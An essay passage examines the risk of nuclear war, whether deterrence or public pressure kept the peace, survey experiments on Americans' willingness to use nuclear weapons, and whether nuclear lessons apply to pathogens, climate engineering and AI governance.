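| Yearly risk | 42 years (1949–1991) | 77 years (1949–2026) | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 96 per cent | 93 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 66 per cent | 46 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 43 per cent | 21 per cent | 2 per cent |

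Surviving the Cold War was only about 2.2 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 2 per cent. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible in 1949 should have been about 69 per cent confident in the lower one by 1991. When the years since then are included, survival is about 4.4 times as likely at the lower risk. At a yearly risk of about 7 per cent, the chance of surviving the Cold War would have been only one in twenty. The record therefore rules out an extremely high risk, but it cannot be used to distinguish an arrangement that will probably last two centuries from one that almost certainly will not.

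The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in the quieter years of the 1970s. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, notes that Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". He may have been too pessimistic, and a war might not have become nuclear. But if the chance of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and zero in every other year, the chance of surviving the whole period was 67 per cent, almost the same as with a steady risk of 1 per cent a year.

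These two histories would call for different precautions. If nearly all the danger comes in crises, governments can avoid most of it by staying out of them. But if the danger comes from equipment and routine, it keeps accumulating in calm years. Bostrom uses the term "state risk" for a danger that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts.

Rendall claims that, without a major change, nuclear war will come sooner or later. That is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed positive level. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82 per cent. The claim therefore needs evidence that the danger is not steadily shrinking, such as the expiry of New START and the return of confrontation between Russia and NATO.

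### Survivor bias

Some people think survival is even weaker evidence than this, because if a nuclear war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study it. Anyone who asks how the Cold War went will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, so on this view the ratio of 2.2 to one falls to one to one. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, makes a general version of this argument and warns that people will underestimate the risk of any kind of disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

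In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the view that our survival is no evidence that the risk was low. A common illustration is a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because he was much more likely to survive if they did. In the same way, people living today can count their survival as evidence that the risk was low. Critics reply that it should not count, because someone has to be alive to do the reasoning.

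Survivor bias does little to weaken the evidence from the absence of nuclear war, because that evidence was weak to begin with. A nuclear war would probably have left many people alive, and they would have known that deterrence had failed. Suppose it would have halved the number of people now able to ask whether the Cold War was survived by good management or by luck. Of all the people who might be asking, about 98 per cent would find that there had been no war if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent, and about 60 per cent would if it was 2 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower risk by a ratio of about 1.6, compared with 2.2 before allowing for survivor bias.

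Bennett points out that the list of known near misses is incomplete because governments keep many records secret, and that the full number is presumably higher. He thinks a better list could set a lower bound on the risk. But journalists and veterans also have reasons to exaggerate how close an incident came to disaster, as the disputes over B-59 and Petrov suggest, so a longer list would help only if historians had checked each case.

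### What forecasters think

Since history gives such loose limits, some researchers ask experts to estimate the risk. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published one of the most careful surveys, which asked 110 experts on nuclear issues and 41 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the forecasters. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent. If those rates continued for 200 years, the chance of such a catastrophe would be 39 per cent by the experts' figure and 9 per cent by the forecasters'.

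The same institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022, in which experts and forecasters had months to debate one another. The median nuclear expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 4 per cent. The debate did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about existential risks in general.

Neither group has a record of predicting nuclear wars, because none has happened since 1945. The forecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to study it for a living. Both surveys concern this century, when the arsenals are much smaller than they were in the 1980s. The surveys suggest that the yearly risk is now nearer the top row of the table than the bottom. But they report informed opinion, and the two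 groups' medians in the 2024 survey differ by a factor of five.

### Whether the bomb kept the peace

Even if nuclear war was unlikely, nuclear weapons may not have been the reason. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period "the long peace" in a 1986 essay. He thought several things had stabilised it, including the simplicity of a world with two superpowers, satellites that let each side watch the other, and the fear of nuclear war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the weapons played a larger part. In his view, they made it so obvious how destructive a major war would be that even a reckless leader would hold back, and in 1981 he argued that their slow spread to more countries might make the world safer.

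In a 1988 essay on what he called the "essential irrelevance" of nuclear weapons, the political scientist John Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a third world war without them. In his view, both countries were broadly content with the result of the Second World War, which they had won, and both remembered how much they had lost in it. Moscow also knew that American industry could win another long war. Mueller compared the extra deterrence from nuclear weapons to the extra fear of jumping from a fiftieth-floor window rather than a fifth-floor one, when most people would not jump from either.

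The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments have often started ruinous conventional wars. Europe's leaders knew in 1939 how destructive the First World War had been, and Hitler started another anyway. But peace among the great powers may need less explanation than either side assumes. Rendall notes that great-power wars have averaged about two a century in modern times, and that their absence since 1945 could be chance. At that rate, the chance of going 42 years without one would be 43 per cent, and the chance of having none from 1945 to 2026 would be about 20 per cent.

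Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday*, reports that conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. But the four recent books he reviews find that the superpowers, above all the United States, kept looking for ways to gain an advantage even after each could retaliate. If nuclear weapons had made them as safe as Waltz thought, they should have stopped competing by then, so it is harder to believe that deterrence worked automatically.

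Waltz and the critics could both be partly right. The political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, wrote that nuclear weapons had brought both "great security and enormous insecurity". Leaders avoid nuclear war because they are afraid of it, and they can be afraid only while it remains possible. This fear restrains a government considering starting a war, but it does not prevent false alarms and may make people more likely to believe them.

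Mueller's view reflects worse on the democracies that built the weapons, because it implies that their citizens accepted a small chance of annihilation for almost no benefit. If Waltz is right, they got a much lower chance of another world war in return for that risk.

### A bargain that suits each generation

Rendall argues that if the defenders of deterrence are right, later generations are worse off, because nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (2007), he wrote that deterrence gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves every generation born after the eventual war to suffer the results. He later called it a "front-loaded good", the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's term for something whose benefits come before its costs.

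Rendall's 2026 article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, explains how a dangerous technology becomes locked in, meaning too costly or difficult to give up. Leaders missed their best chance to stop the bomb in the 1940s, when they still disagreed about the danger. After that, each generation could reasonably prefer the small chance of a nuclear war in its own time to the trouble of replacing deterrence. Rendall extends the argument to climate engineering and possibly artificial intelligence.

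Whether deterrence is a good bargain for people now alive depends on how many deaths it prevents and how likely nuclear war is. Suppose it prevents two great-power wars a century, each of which would have killed 3 per cent of the population, roughly the global toll of the Second World War. That spares each person an average yearly risk of death of 0.06 per cent. If a nuclear war would kill half the population, deterrence prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, only when the yearly risk of nuclear war is below 0.12 per cent. If each prevented war would have killed about one in seven people, as the Second World War did in the Soviet Union, the threshold would be nearly 0.6 per cent. At the American death rate of about 0.3 per cent, it would be about 0.012 per cent.

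Rendall thinks the real yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, which leaves a wide range. But if it is anywhere near one in a hundred, deterrence was a bad gamble even for people alive at the time, unless they valued something besides survival, such as not living under Soviet rule. In that case, selfishness towards later generations would not be enough to explain why they kept the weapons.

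The surveys Rendall cites suggest that people were not making this calculation anyway. In the 1980s, 44 per cent of one group of New Hampshire students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more, and 88 per cent did not expect or want to survive it. Yet when researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Many also thought they could do nothing about it.

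Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, explains why states keep their nuclear weapons without relying on anyone's calculations. A state that deploys them builds factories and bases for them, writes them into its military plans and provokes its rivals to respond. It also makes the weapons part of its national identity and teaches its officials a story that justifies them, so doubters risk losing their influence over nuclear policy. Other states come to accept its arsenal as a fact. A government that wanted to disarm would have to undo all of this, and Walker finds that no fully fledged nuclear weapon state has done so or come close. South Africa dismantled its few warheads around 1990, but it had not yet built its armed forces and its politics around them.

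Lock-in has not stopped governments from making large cuts to their nuclear arsenals. Rendall regards Gorbachev, who had never faced a contested national election, as the main exception to the pattern of delay. Deep concern about nuclear war, along with economic trouble, led him to make dramatic offers to the West. The West's elected governments agreed to smaller arsenals, but Rendall thinks they missed the opportunity for a lasting settlement, giving it less priority than they had given to winning the Cold War.

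## Whether public pressure made nuclear war less likely

Gorbachev made his offers to Western governments that had just faced some of the largest demonstrations in their history. If the demonstrators changed policy, citizens had more control over nuclear weapons than Runciman or van Buuren allows. But public influence reduces danger only when the public favors safer policies, and American voters had sometimes rewarded candidates who promised more missiles. Cremer and Kemp's hope that wider participation would lower the risk therefore depends on what people would choose. Public pressure could also change policy without making war much less likely.

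### Fallout and the test ban

Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, made fallout a political issue. Fallout from the test landed on inhabited Pacific atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Women in one district of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and the campaign had collected more than 30 million signatures across Japan by 1955. Adlai Stevenson proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests during his 1956 presidential campaign. He lost badly, but opposition to testing continued. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists, and later that year researchers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them.

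The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests the following April despite protests. In 1963 the same powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case that protest mattered, in his three-volume history *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003). In government records from several countries, he found officials who disliked the protesters but kept adjusting policy because of them. His best evidence is what officials said in private, where they had little reason to flatter protesters. In 1958, Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than even thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies.

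Other historians attribute the treaty to strategy. The Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the treaty as part of a wider European settlement under which West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. These explanations show better than Wittner's why the treaty came in 1963, when the fallout protests were already several years old, but they are weaker on why it concerned testing. Governments could have pursued many other arms agreements, and they had been negotiating about this one since 1958 largely because people were afraid of strontium in milk.

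The treaty still allowed underground tests, which is consistent with both accounts. These tests spread little fallout, so the public cared less about them. They were also hard to detect from abroad, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

Kennedy also influenced public opinion on the treaty. Letters to Congress reportedly ran about fifteen to one against it at first, and he needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. He encouraged the magazine editor Norman Cousins and other campaigners to organise support, and by September polls showed roughly 80 per cent of Americans in favour. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A decade of protest had given Kennedy allies to call on, but in those weeks he led public opinion at least as much as he followed it.

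The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but did much less to slow the arms race. The United States exploded more bombs in tests after 1963 than before, and France and China, which had not signed, still tested in the open air. With the fallout mostly gone, many people lost interest and the movement shrank. The treaty may have made war slightly less likely by improving relations between Washington and Moscow, but the public had pressed governments to remove the danger of cancer from fallout.

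### The freeze and the European missiles

The protests of the 1980s targeted nuclear war more directly. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and in 1982 ten states voted on a freeze and all but Arizona approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but about three weeks later it also voted money for the MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

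No freeze ever took effect, but Reagan's language changed. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, a statement he and Gorbachev would make jointly more than three years later. He also told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. He may have been trying to weaken the campaign, but he had publicly committed himself to a view that some of his officials had seemed to doubt.

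In Western Europe the dispute was over NATO's decision in December 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own new ones. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand national members at the end of the 1970s to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s. Estimates that include members of local groups reach about 250,000, so the figure of two million that is sometimes cited is far too high.

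The marchers were on the losing side of the elections that mattered most. West Germans re-elected Helmut Kohl's government in March 1983, and Britons re-elected Margaret Thatcher's in June, after Labour had campaigned on giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. The missiles began arriving in November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Four years later, both sides agreed in the INF Treaty to eliminate their missiles of this kind.

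Supporters of the movement point to the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own equivalent missiles. European protesters and Social Democrats were already calling for zero, and Reagan needed an answer to them. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. When Gorbachev accepted in 1987, Washington could hardly withdraw its own proposal. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in a 1991 article that Western firmness alone could not explain this outcome, and that the European origins of the zero option and new ideas in Moscow also mattered. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how some of those ideas reached Soviet leaders through scientists and doctors who met their Western colleagues. If he is right, Western campaigners may have influenced the unelected Soviet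 government more than their own governments.

Jeffrey Herf reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *War by Other Means* (1991). In his account, the Soviet Union was counting on West German protest to stop the deployment without Soviet concessions, and it bargained seriously only after the protests failed. In 1981 the Soviet Union would have had little reason to destroy missiles it already had in exchange for a promise that NATO would not deploy new ones.

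Both sides can be right about different stages. Without the protests, NATO might never have proposed that it and the Soviet Union eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. If the protests had stopped the deployment in 1983, NATO would have had no such missiles to trade, though Gorbachev might have cut his own anyway for economic reasons. The marchers got the result they wanted through a deployment they had tried to prevent. Nobody planned this, so it is poor evidence that citizens were directing policy.

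The INF Treaty probably did more than the test ban to reduce the chance of war. Some of the American missiles could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, which left Soviet officers very little time to recognise a false alarm. Removing the missiles gave those officers more time.

### Why a majority was not enough

Falk (1984), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Renewal of Democracy*, offered an explanation for the freeze's failure while the campaign was still going on. He wrote that people who want peace usually think about strengthening the United Nations, changing the ideology of important states or finding non-violent ways to provide security, and that they treat arms control as a matter between governments. He thought this overlooked how a state makes its policy on war and answers to its own society. This mattered, in his view, because American voters could not turn their wish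 for less nuclear risk into policy.

The events of 1983 and 1984 fit this view well. Polls found large majorities for a freeze, and the government went on building. But officials did not have to overrule the electorate, because voters chose Reagan knowing that he opposed a freeze, and the House members who voted for the resolution and then for the MX were accountable to voters for both votes. Congress could also force a change in policy when enough of its members cared. In 1992 it made a reluctant George H. W. Bush halt nuclear testing, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so the case does not refute Falk's view of the Cold War, but Congress needed no new constitutional powers to stop the tests.

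In 1986, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick identified a simpler obstacle to public pressure. Americans told them that they didn't name nuclear war as the country's most important problem because it was too distant and too far beyond their control. Yet many Americans called it a grave danger when interviewers asked about it directly.

Direct poll questions about nuclear war show whether people worry about it when prompted, while open questions about the country's biggest problem show what is already on their minds. Elections depend heavily on the latter. Suppose that 75 per cent of voters favour a freeze but only 4 per cent would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes the freeze can lose at most 4 points over the issue, and fewer if some of those voters also oppose it. Unemployment can lose a candidate far more votes. A government can therefore ignore a large majority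 on nuclear policy, without any bureaucratic conspiracy, when those voters put other issues first.

This sense of helplessness may also explain why the movements came in waves. Ordinary people could understand a test ban or an arms freeze and sign a petition for it, but general anxiety about deterrence gave them no specific remedy to support. Falk's argument fits the survey research here, since people who believe that no vote can affect nuclear policy have a good reason not to vote on it.

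### Two neutral countries decide

Swiss citizens had a direct say over nuclear weapons, which the American ballots did not give voters. In 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons if defence required them. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote on a constitutional ban, and on 1 April 1962 about 65 per cent of voters rejected it. In May 1963 about 62 per cent rejected a Social Democratic proposal to require a referendum on any decision to acquire the weapons. Women could not vote in Swiss national elections until 1971, so they had no say in either decision.

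By a procedural definition of democracy, the Swiss referendums are among the clearest nuclear decisions that any electorate has made. Voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons and then rejected a proposal to reserve the decision for themselves. Switzerland never built a bomb, because its officials studied the idea for years, found it expensive and difficult, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1977. The safer outcome owed little to the referendums, which had left the government free to build one.

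Public opinion moved further in Sweden. The commander of the armed forces began arguing openly for a Swedish bomb in the 1950s, and a 1957 poll found about 40 per cent of Swedes in favour and 36 per cent against. The ruling Social Democrats were badly split. Their women's organisation publicly opposed the weapons, and a group formed in 1958 to campaign against them. By 1965 support had fallen to about 17 per cent and opposition had risen to nearly 70 per cent. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option of building a bomb.

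Sweden is probably the best example of a democratic public helping to turn its country away from nuclear weapons. The debate there was real, even though officials concealed some continuing bomb research by calling it research into protection against nuclear attack. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards acquiring the bomb, but opposition within his own party made him postpone the decision, and the delay gave other objections time to accumulate. Sweden also had other reasons to decide against the bomb. Some officers lost their enthusiasm because it would have taken money from aircraft and conventional forces, and Sweden's leaders had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

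Sweden was an easier case than the United States or Britain. Swedes were deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, which most of their soldiers had never handled and no local economy depended on. They also argued for about a decade before anyone had to choose, whereas a president in a crisis might have to guess public opinion within days.

### What Americans say they would do

Researchers use survey experiments to find out what a public might want in a war. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so any difference in the answers should come from the detail that changed. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a national sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about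 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. That share was 39 per cent when conventional missiles had a 70 per cent chance, and 51 per cent when they had a 45 per cent chance. Those who objected to the nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against Americans or their allies, and few seemed to think that a country must never carry out such a strike.

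Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, posed a starker moral choice. In July 2015 they gave a representative American sample a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops on to Tehran and lose 20,000 of them, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 60 per cent approved of the bombing, which would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan said approval stayed almost the same when the bomb would kill two million (Harvard Crimson, 2017).

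Ordinary polls had suggested that Americans were growing more uneasy about the use of nuclear weapons. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that 85 per cent approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945, but only 46 per cent still thought them right in 2015. But those polls were about an old war whose outcome everyone knew, and they did not make people choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of their own soldiers. Many who supported bombing Iran also said that Iranian civilians shared the blame because they had not overthrown their government, even though Iranians do not live in a democracy.

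Some people approve of whatever a president does in wartime, including a strike they would not have chosen. When Sagan and Valentino asked which option people preferred, somewhat fewer chose the nuclear strike than approved of it. But approval may matter more to an elected president, because it shows whether voters would punish him afterwards.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the Iranian scenario with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers at risk. The United States would win the ground war in every version. When the story gave no figure for American deaths and mentioned only political tension at home, about 14 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent did. For a bombing that would kill two million, support rose from about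 15 to 36 per cent.

Since support rose steadily with the number of soldiers, it must have been below half at 20,000. In the 2015 experiment, which used that figure, more than half had preferred the strike. Opinion may have softened, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend, because Slovic and colleagues recruited people who take online surveys for pay and balanced them between the parties.

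When fewer than 8,000 soldiers were at risk, respondents were about as willing to kill two million civilians as 100,000. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues explain this by "psychic numbing", the way feelings fail to grow in proportion to the number of victims. Comparing the two bombs increased support for a strike in some cases. People who had first seen only the bomb that would kill two million became more likely to support some nuclear strike once they were offered the smaller one as well, because killing 100,000 now looked moderate. American presidents also choose from a list of prepared options, so they may be open to the same effect.

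People's attitudes to punishment predicted their answers better than their party did. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight harsh views each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Overall, 44 per cent of Republicans and 21 per cent of Democrats preferred the smaller strike. Among people who held at least five of the eight views, 47 per cent in each party preferred it.

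### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, gives a more hopeful account. In a 1999 article and a 2007 book, she argued that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong, developed after 1945 and helped restrain American leaders. Public opinion is part of her explanation. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in Korea, the reaction abroad was so strong that Clement Attlee flew to Washington. In March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which implies that it was constraining them.

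That remark also shows that leaders resented the constraint, which is not the same as believing that using the bomb was wrong. T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders keep up because they worry about their country's reputation. The United States also had military reasons for restraint in Korea, where it had few good targets for atomic bombs and did not want a wider war with the Soviet Union. American opinion did not reliably favour caution. In a Gallup poll in late 1951, about half the public supported using atomic bombs on military targets in Korea. Much of the pressure against using them came from allies and from Asia, so those who restrained Truman largely could not vote in American elections.

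Survey experiments may also miss how a taboo works. In each of these stories, military leaders have already presented a nuclear strike to the president as a reasonable option, but a strong taboo would have kept anyone from proposing it. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that the most important restraint is "the fact that we think of them as different from conventional weapons". Respondents read that the generals regard nuclear and conventional weapons as alternatives, which implies that the two are not so different.

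Other experiments suggest that opinion is easy to move, and *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that support for bombing the Iranian city fell when they reminded people of the rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result by vividly describing what a nuclear explosion does. Their study, which the War Prevention Initiative summarises, concluded that the taboo, "if it exists, is fragile". If a paragraph of description can lower support for a strike, a wartime broadcast about dead American soldiers can presumably raise it.

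Public support for a nuclear strike also depends on the enemy. Smetana and colleagues cite work by Lauren Sukin that found little support among Americans and South Koreans for striking Russia or North Korea first, and a study by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko that found low support for nuclear strikes on North Korea even in retaliation. Unlike Iran, both countries can respond with nuclear weapons. The gravest danger during the Cold War was a war with the Soviet Union, where fear of retaliation gave the public and its leaders the same reason to hold back. The experiments about Iran are more relevant to wars like those in Korea and Vietnam, where American voters might well have tolerated a nuclear strike that their presidents decided against.

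Russians seem at least as wary. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes a survey in which 64 per cent opposed even a demonstration explosion and 71 per cent opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite the government's threats. People in a repressive state may not tell an interviewer what they think, but respondents trying to please the Kremlin would probably have expressed more support for using nuclear weapons.

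### Whether officials would listen

Public pressure affects the risk only if leaders pay attention to it. In late 2024 or early 2025, Smetana and colleagues tested this on people closer to government: 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants imagined that they were advising the president or prime minister after an Iranian chemical attack had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops. In the scenario, a nuclear strike was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the remaining chemical weapons. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, others that 81 per cent opposed it. The table shows how many said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike.

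| Group | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34 per cent | 57 per cent |
| British government employees | 26 per cent | 42 per cent |
| British members of parliament | 19 per cent | 35 per cent |

The difference among the parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. When the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack instead, public opinion changed the share advising nuclear retaliation by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and most of those results could have been due to chance.

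This is the most direct evidence that public preferences could influence a decision to use nuclear weapons first, which Falk would not have expected. But that influence was limited, since a third of the American officials would have advised a nuclear strike even with four-fifths of the public opposed. The officials were also ordinary government employees answering an online survey, with neither their careers nor a city at risk. A real adviser might care more about public opinion, or be too frightened to think about it.

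Together with the Iranian surveys, the experiment weakens the simple claim that more democracy means less risk. Officials who listen to the public would be more cautious when the public is cautious, but more willing to strike when voters want their soldiers home. Smetana and colleagues note that other research has found officials strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even for a large military advantage. In a war that voters wanted to end with a nuclear strike, guardians who ignored the public might do less harm than representatives who obeyed it.

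However, people who want more democratic control generally want Congress to vote, or a citizens' assembly to study the policy beforehand. Few want opinion polls to decide whether to launch missiles. The experiments in which people received more information, and the Swedish debate, suggest that time to think can make a public more careful, but they do not show that this caution would last through a war. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino 2025) examines how people respond to conflicting messages, which is closer to real politics, where someone will always argue for the bomb.

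### South Korea

In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about 76 per cent of South Koreans favoured building nuclear weapons, which their democracy does not have. North Korea has dozens of warheads, and many South Koreans doubt that an American president would risk an American city to defend Seoul. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly argued for a South Korean bomb, which led to closer nuclear coordination with Washington.

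South Korean public support for a nuclear bomb is weaker than the headline figure suggests. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60 per cent supported a bomb, but support fell below 40 per cent when interviewers mentioned consequences such as economic sanctions. Officials and experts are even less supportive. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, only about a third of South Korean specialists were in favour.

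War nearby has pushed other publics the same way. Onderco's *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, and found that they had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence after Russia invaded Ukraine. Americans, who feel less exposed, are more likely to oppose a larger US nuclear arsenal than to support one. Verasight's *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* found 39 per cent against and 28 per cent in favour in March 2026, a month after New START expired.

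A South Korean bomb might deter the North, or it might give both Koreas a reason to strike first in a crisis and encourage Japan to build its own. If it would raise the danger, South Korea is safer because its leaders have not built the bomb that most voters tell pollsters they want. But in 2025 those voters elected Lee Jae-myung, who opposed building one, though the election was mostly about Yoon's attempt to impose martial law.

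## Whether the nuclear case carries over to other technologies

South Koreans who want a nuclear bomb know roughly what it would do and which governments already have one. People know less about the other technologies to which they apply the lessons of the Cold War. Between them, Runciman, Bostrom and Rendall apply their arguments about the bomb to climate change, climate engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Bess adds engineered pandemics and thinks all these dangers need global solutions. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* recommends using the bomb's history as a warning of possible dangers rather than as a detailed guide.

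Four features of nuclear weapons helped people live beside them for decades:

- Few actors owned them, and all of those were states, so each knew whom to threaten.
- Their materials were scarce, so new owners appeared slowly and inspectors had something to count.
- Their owners mostly gained by not using them.
- After Hiroshima, anyone could picture what they did.

### Owners and materials

The number of owners matters because each one might use the weapon. Suppose every owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody uses it that year is then about 0.9 per cent with nine owners and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

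Engineered pathogens could have many more owners than nuclear weapons. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that genetic engineering that might create a deadly pathogen is much cheaper and far more widely available than atomic energy production. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that terrorists and disturbed individuals may now be a bigger danger than governments, because AI and biotechnology are spreading the necessary knowledge. One of its examples, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, also gives reason for doubt. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used nerve gas. Making a pathogen into a weapon was hard then, and experts disagree about how much easier it has become.

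Deterrence would work badly against such a group. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to name its culprit, a scientist at an army laboratory who had just killed himself, and a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the victim does not know whom to punish, the probability of retaliation is close to zero, and threatening more damage will not deter an attack.

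Climate engineering would probably need a state. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form droplets that reflect sunlight. Sulphur is plentiful, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) puts the cost at a few tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree of cooling, which quite a few governments could afford. Private experiments have been tiny. A balloon launched from south-east England in 2022 released 400 grams of sulphur dioxide, whereas the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released 10 to 15 million tonnes and cooled the world by up to half a degree.

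One determined government could still set the temperature for everyone, because countries that wanted less cooling could not easily remove the particles. Economists call this "free-driving". A nuclear-armed state can also harm the whole world, but it has to fear retaliation, whereas a government cooling the planet might believe it was helping everyone.

Only a few organisations build the most powerful AI systems, but most of them are companies rather than governments. Training these systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers therefore think it may be easier to govern hardware than to monitor what AI systems can do. But these chips also have many ordinary uses. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points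 out that it spreads easily once its developer releases its weights, the numbers that training produces.

Inspectors would also have to check companies as well as governments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found this task fairly similar to nuclear inspection. It predicted that states would accept only checks on AI that were less burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI's dangers a lower priority. This could change as the risks became more pressing, according to the paper.

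### Gains from holding back

A nuclear missile gave its owner whatever protection deterrence offered while it stayed in its silo, and firing it would have done the owner much more harm than leaving it there. Most governments have a similar reason not to use contagious pathogens, since an epidemic would probably reach their own people, but this would not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

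The benefits of climate engineering and AI come from using them. Sulphate particles cool the planet only while they are in the air, and AI companies earn money when people use their systems. Holding back means giving up these benefits every day, so eighty years of nuclear restraint are weak evidence that governments or companies would hold back with these technologies.

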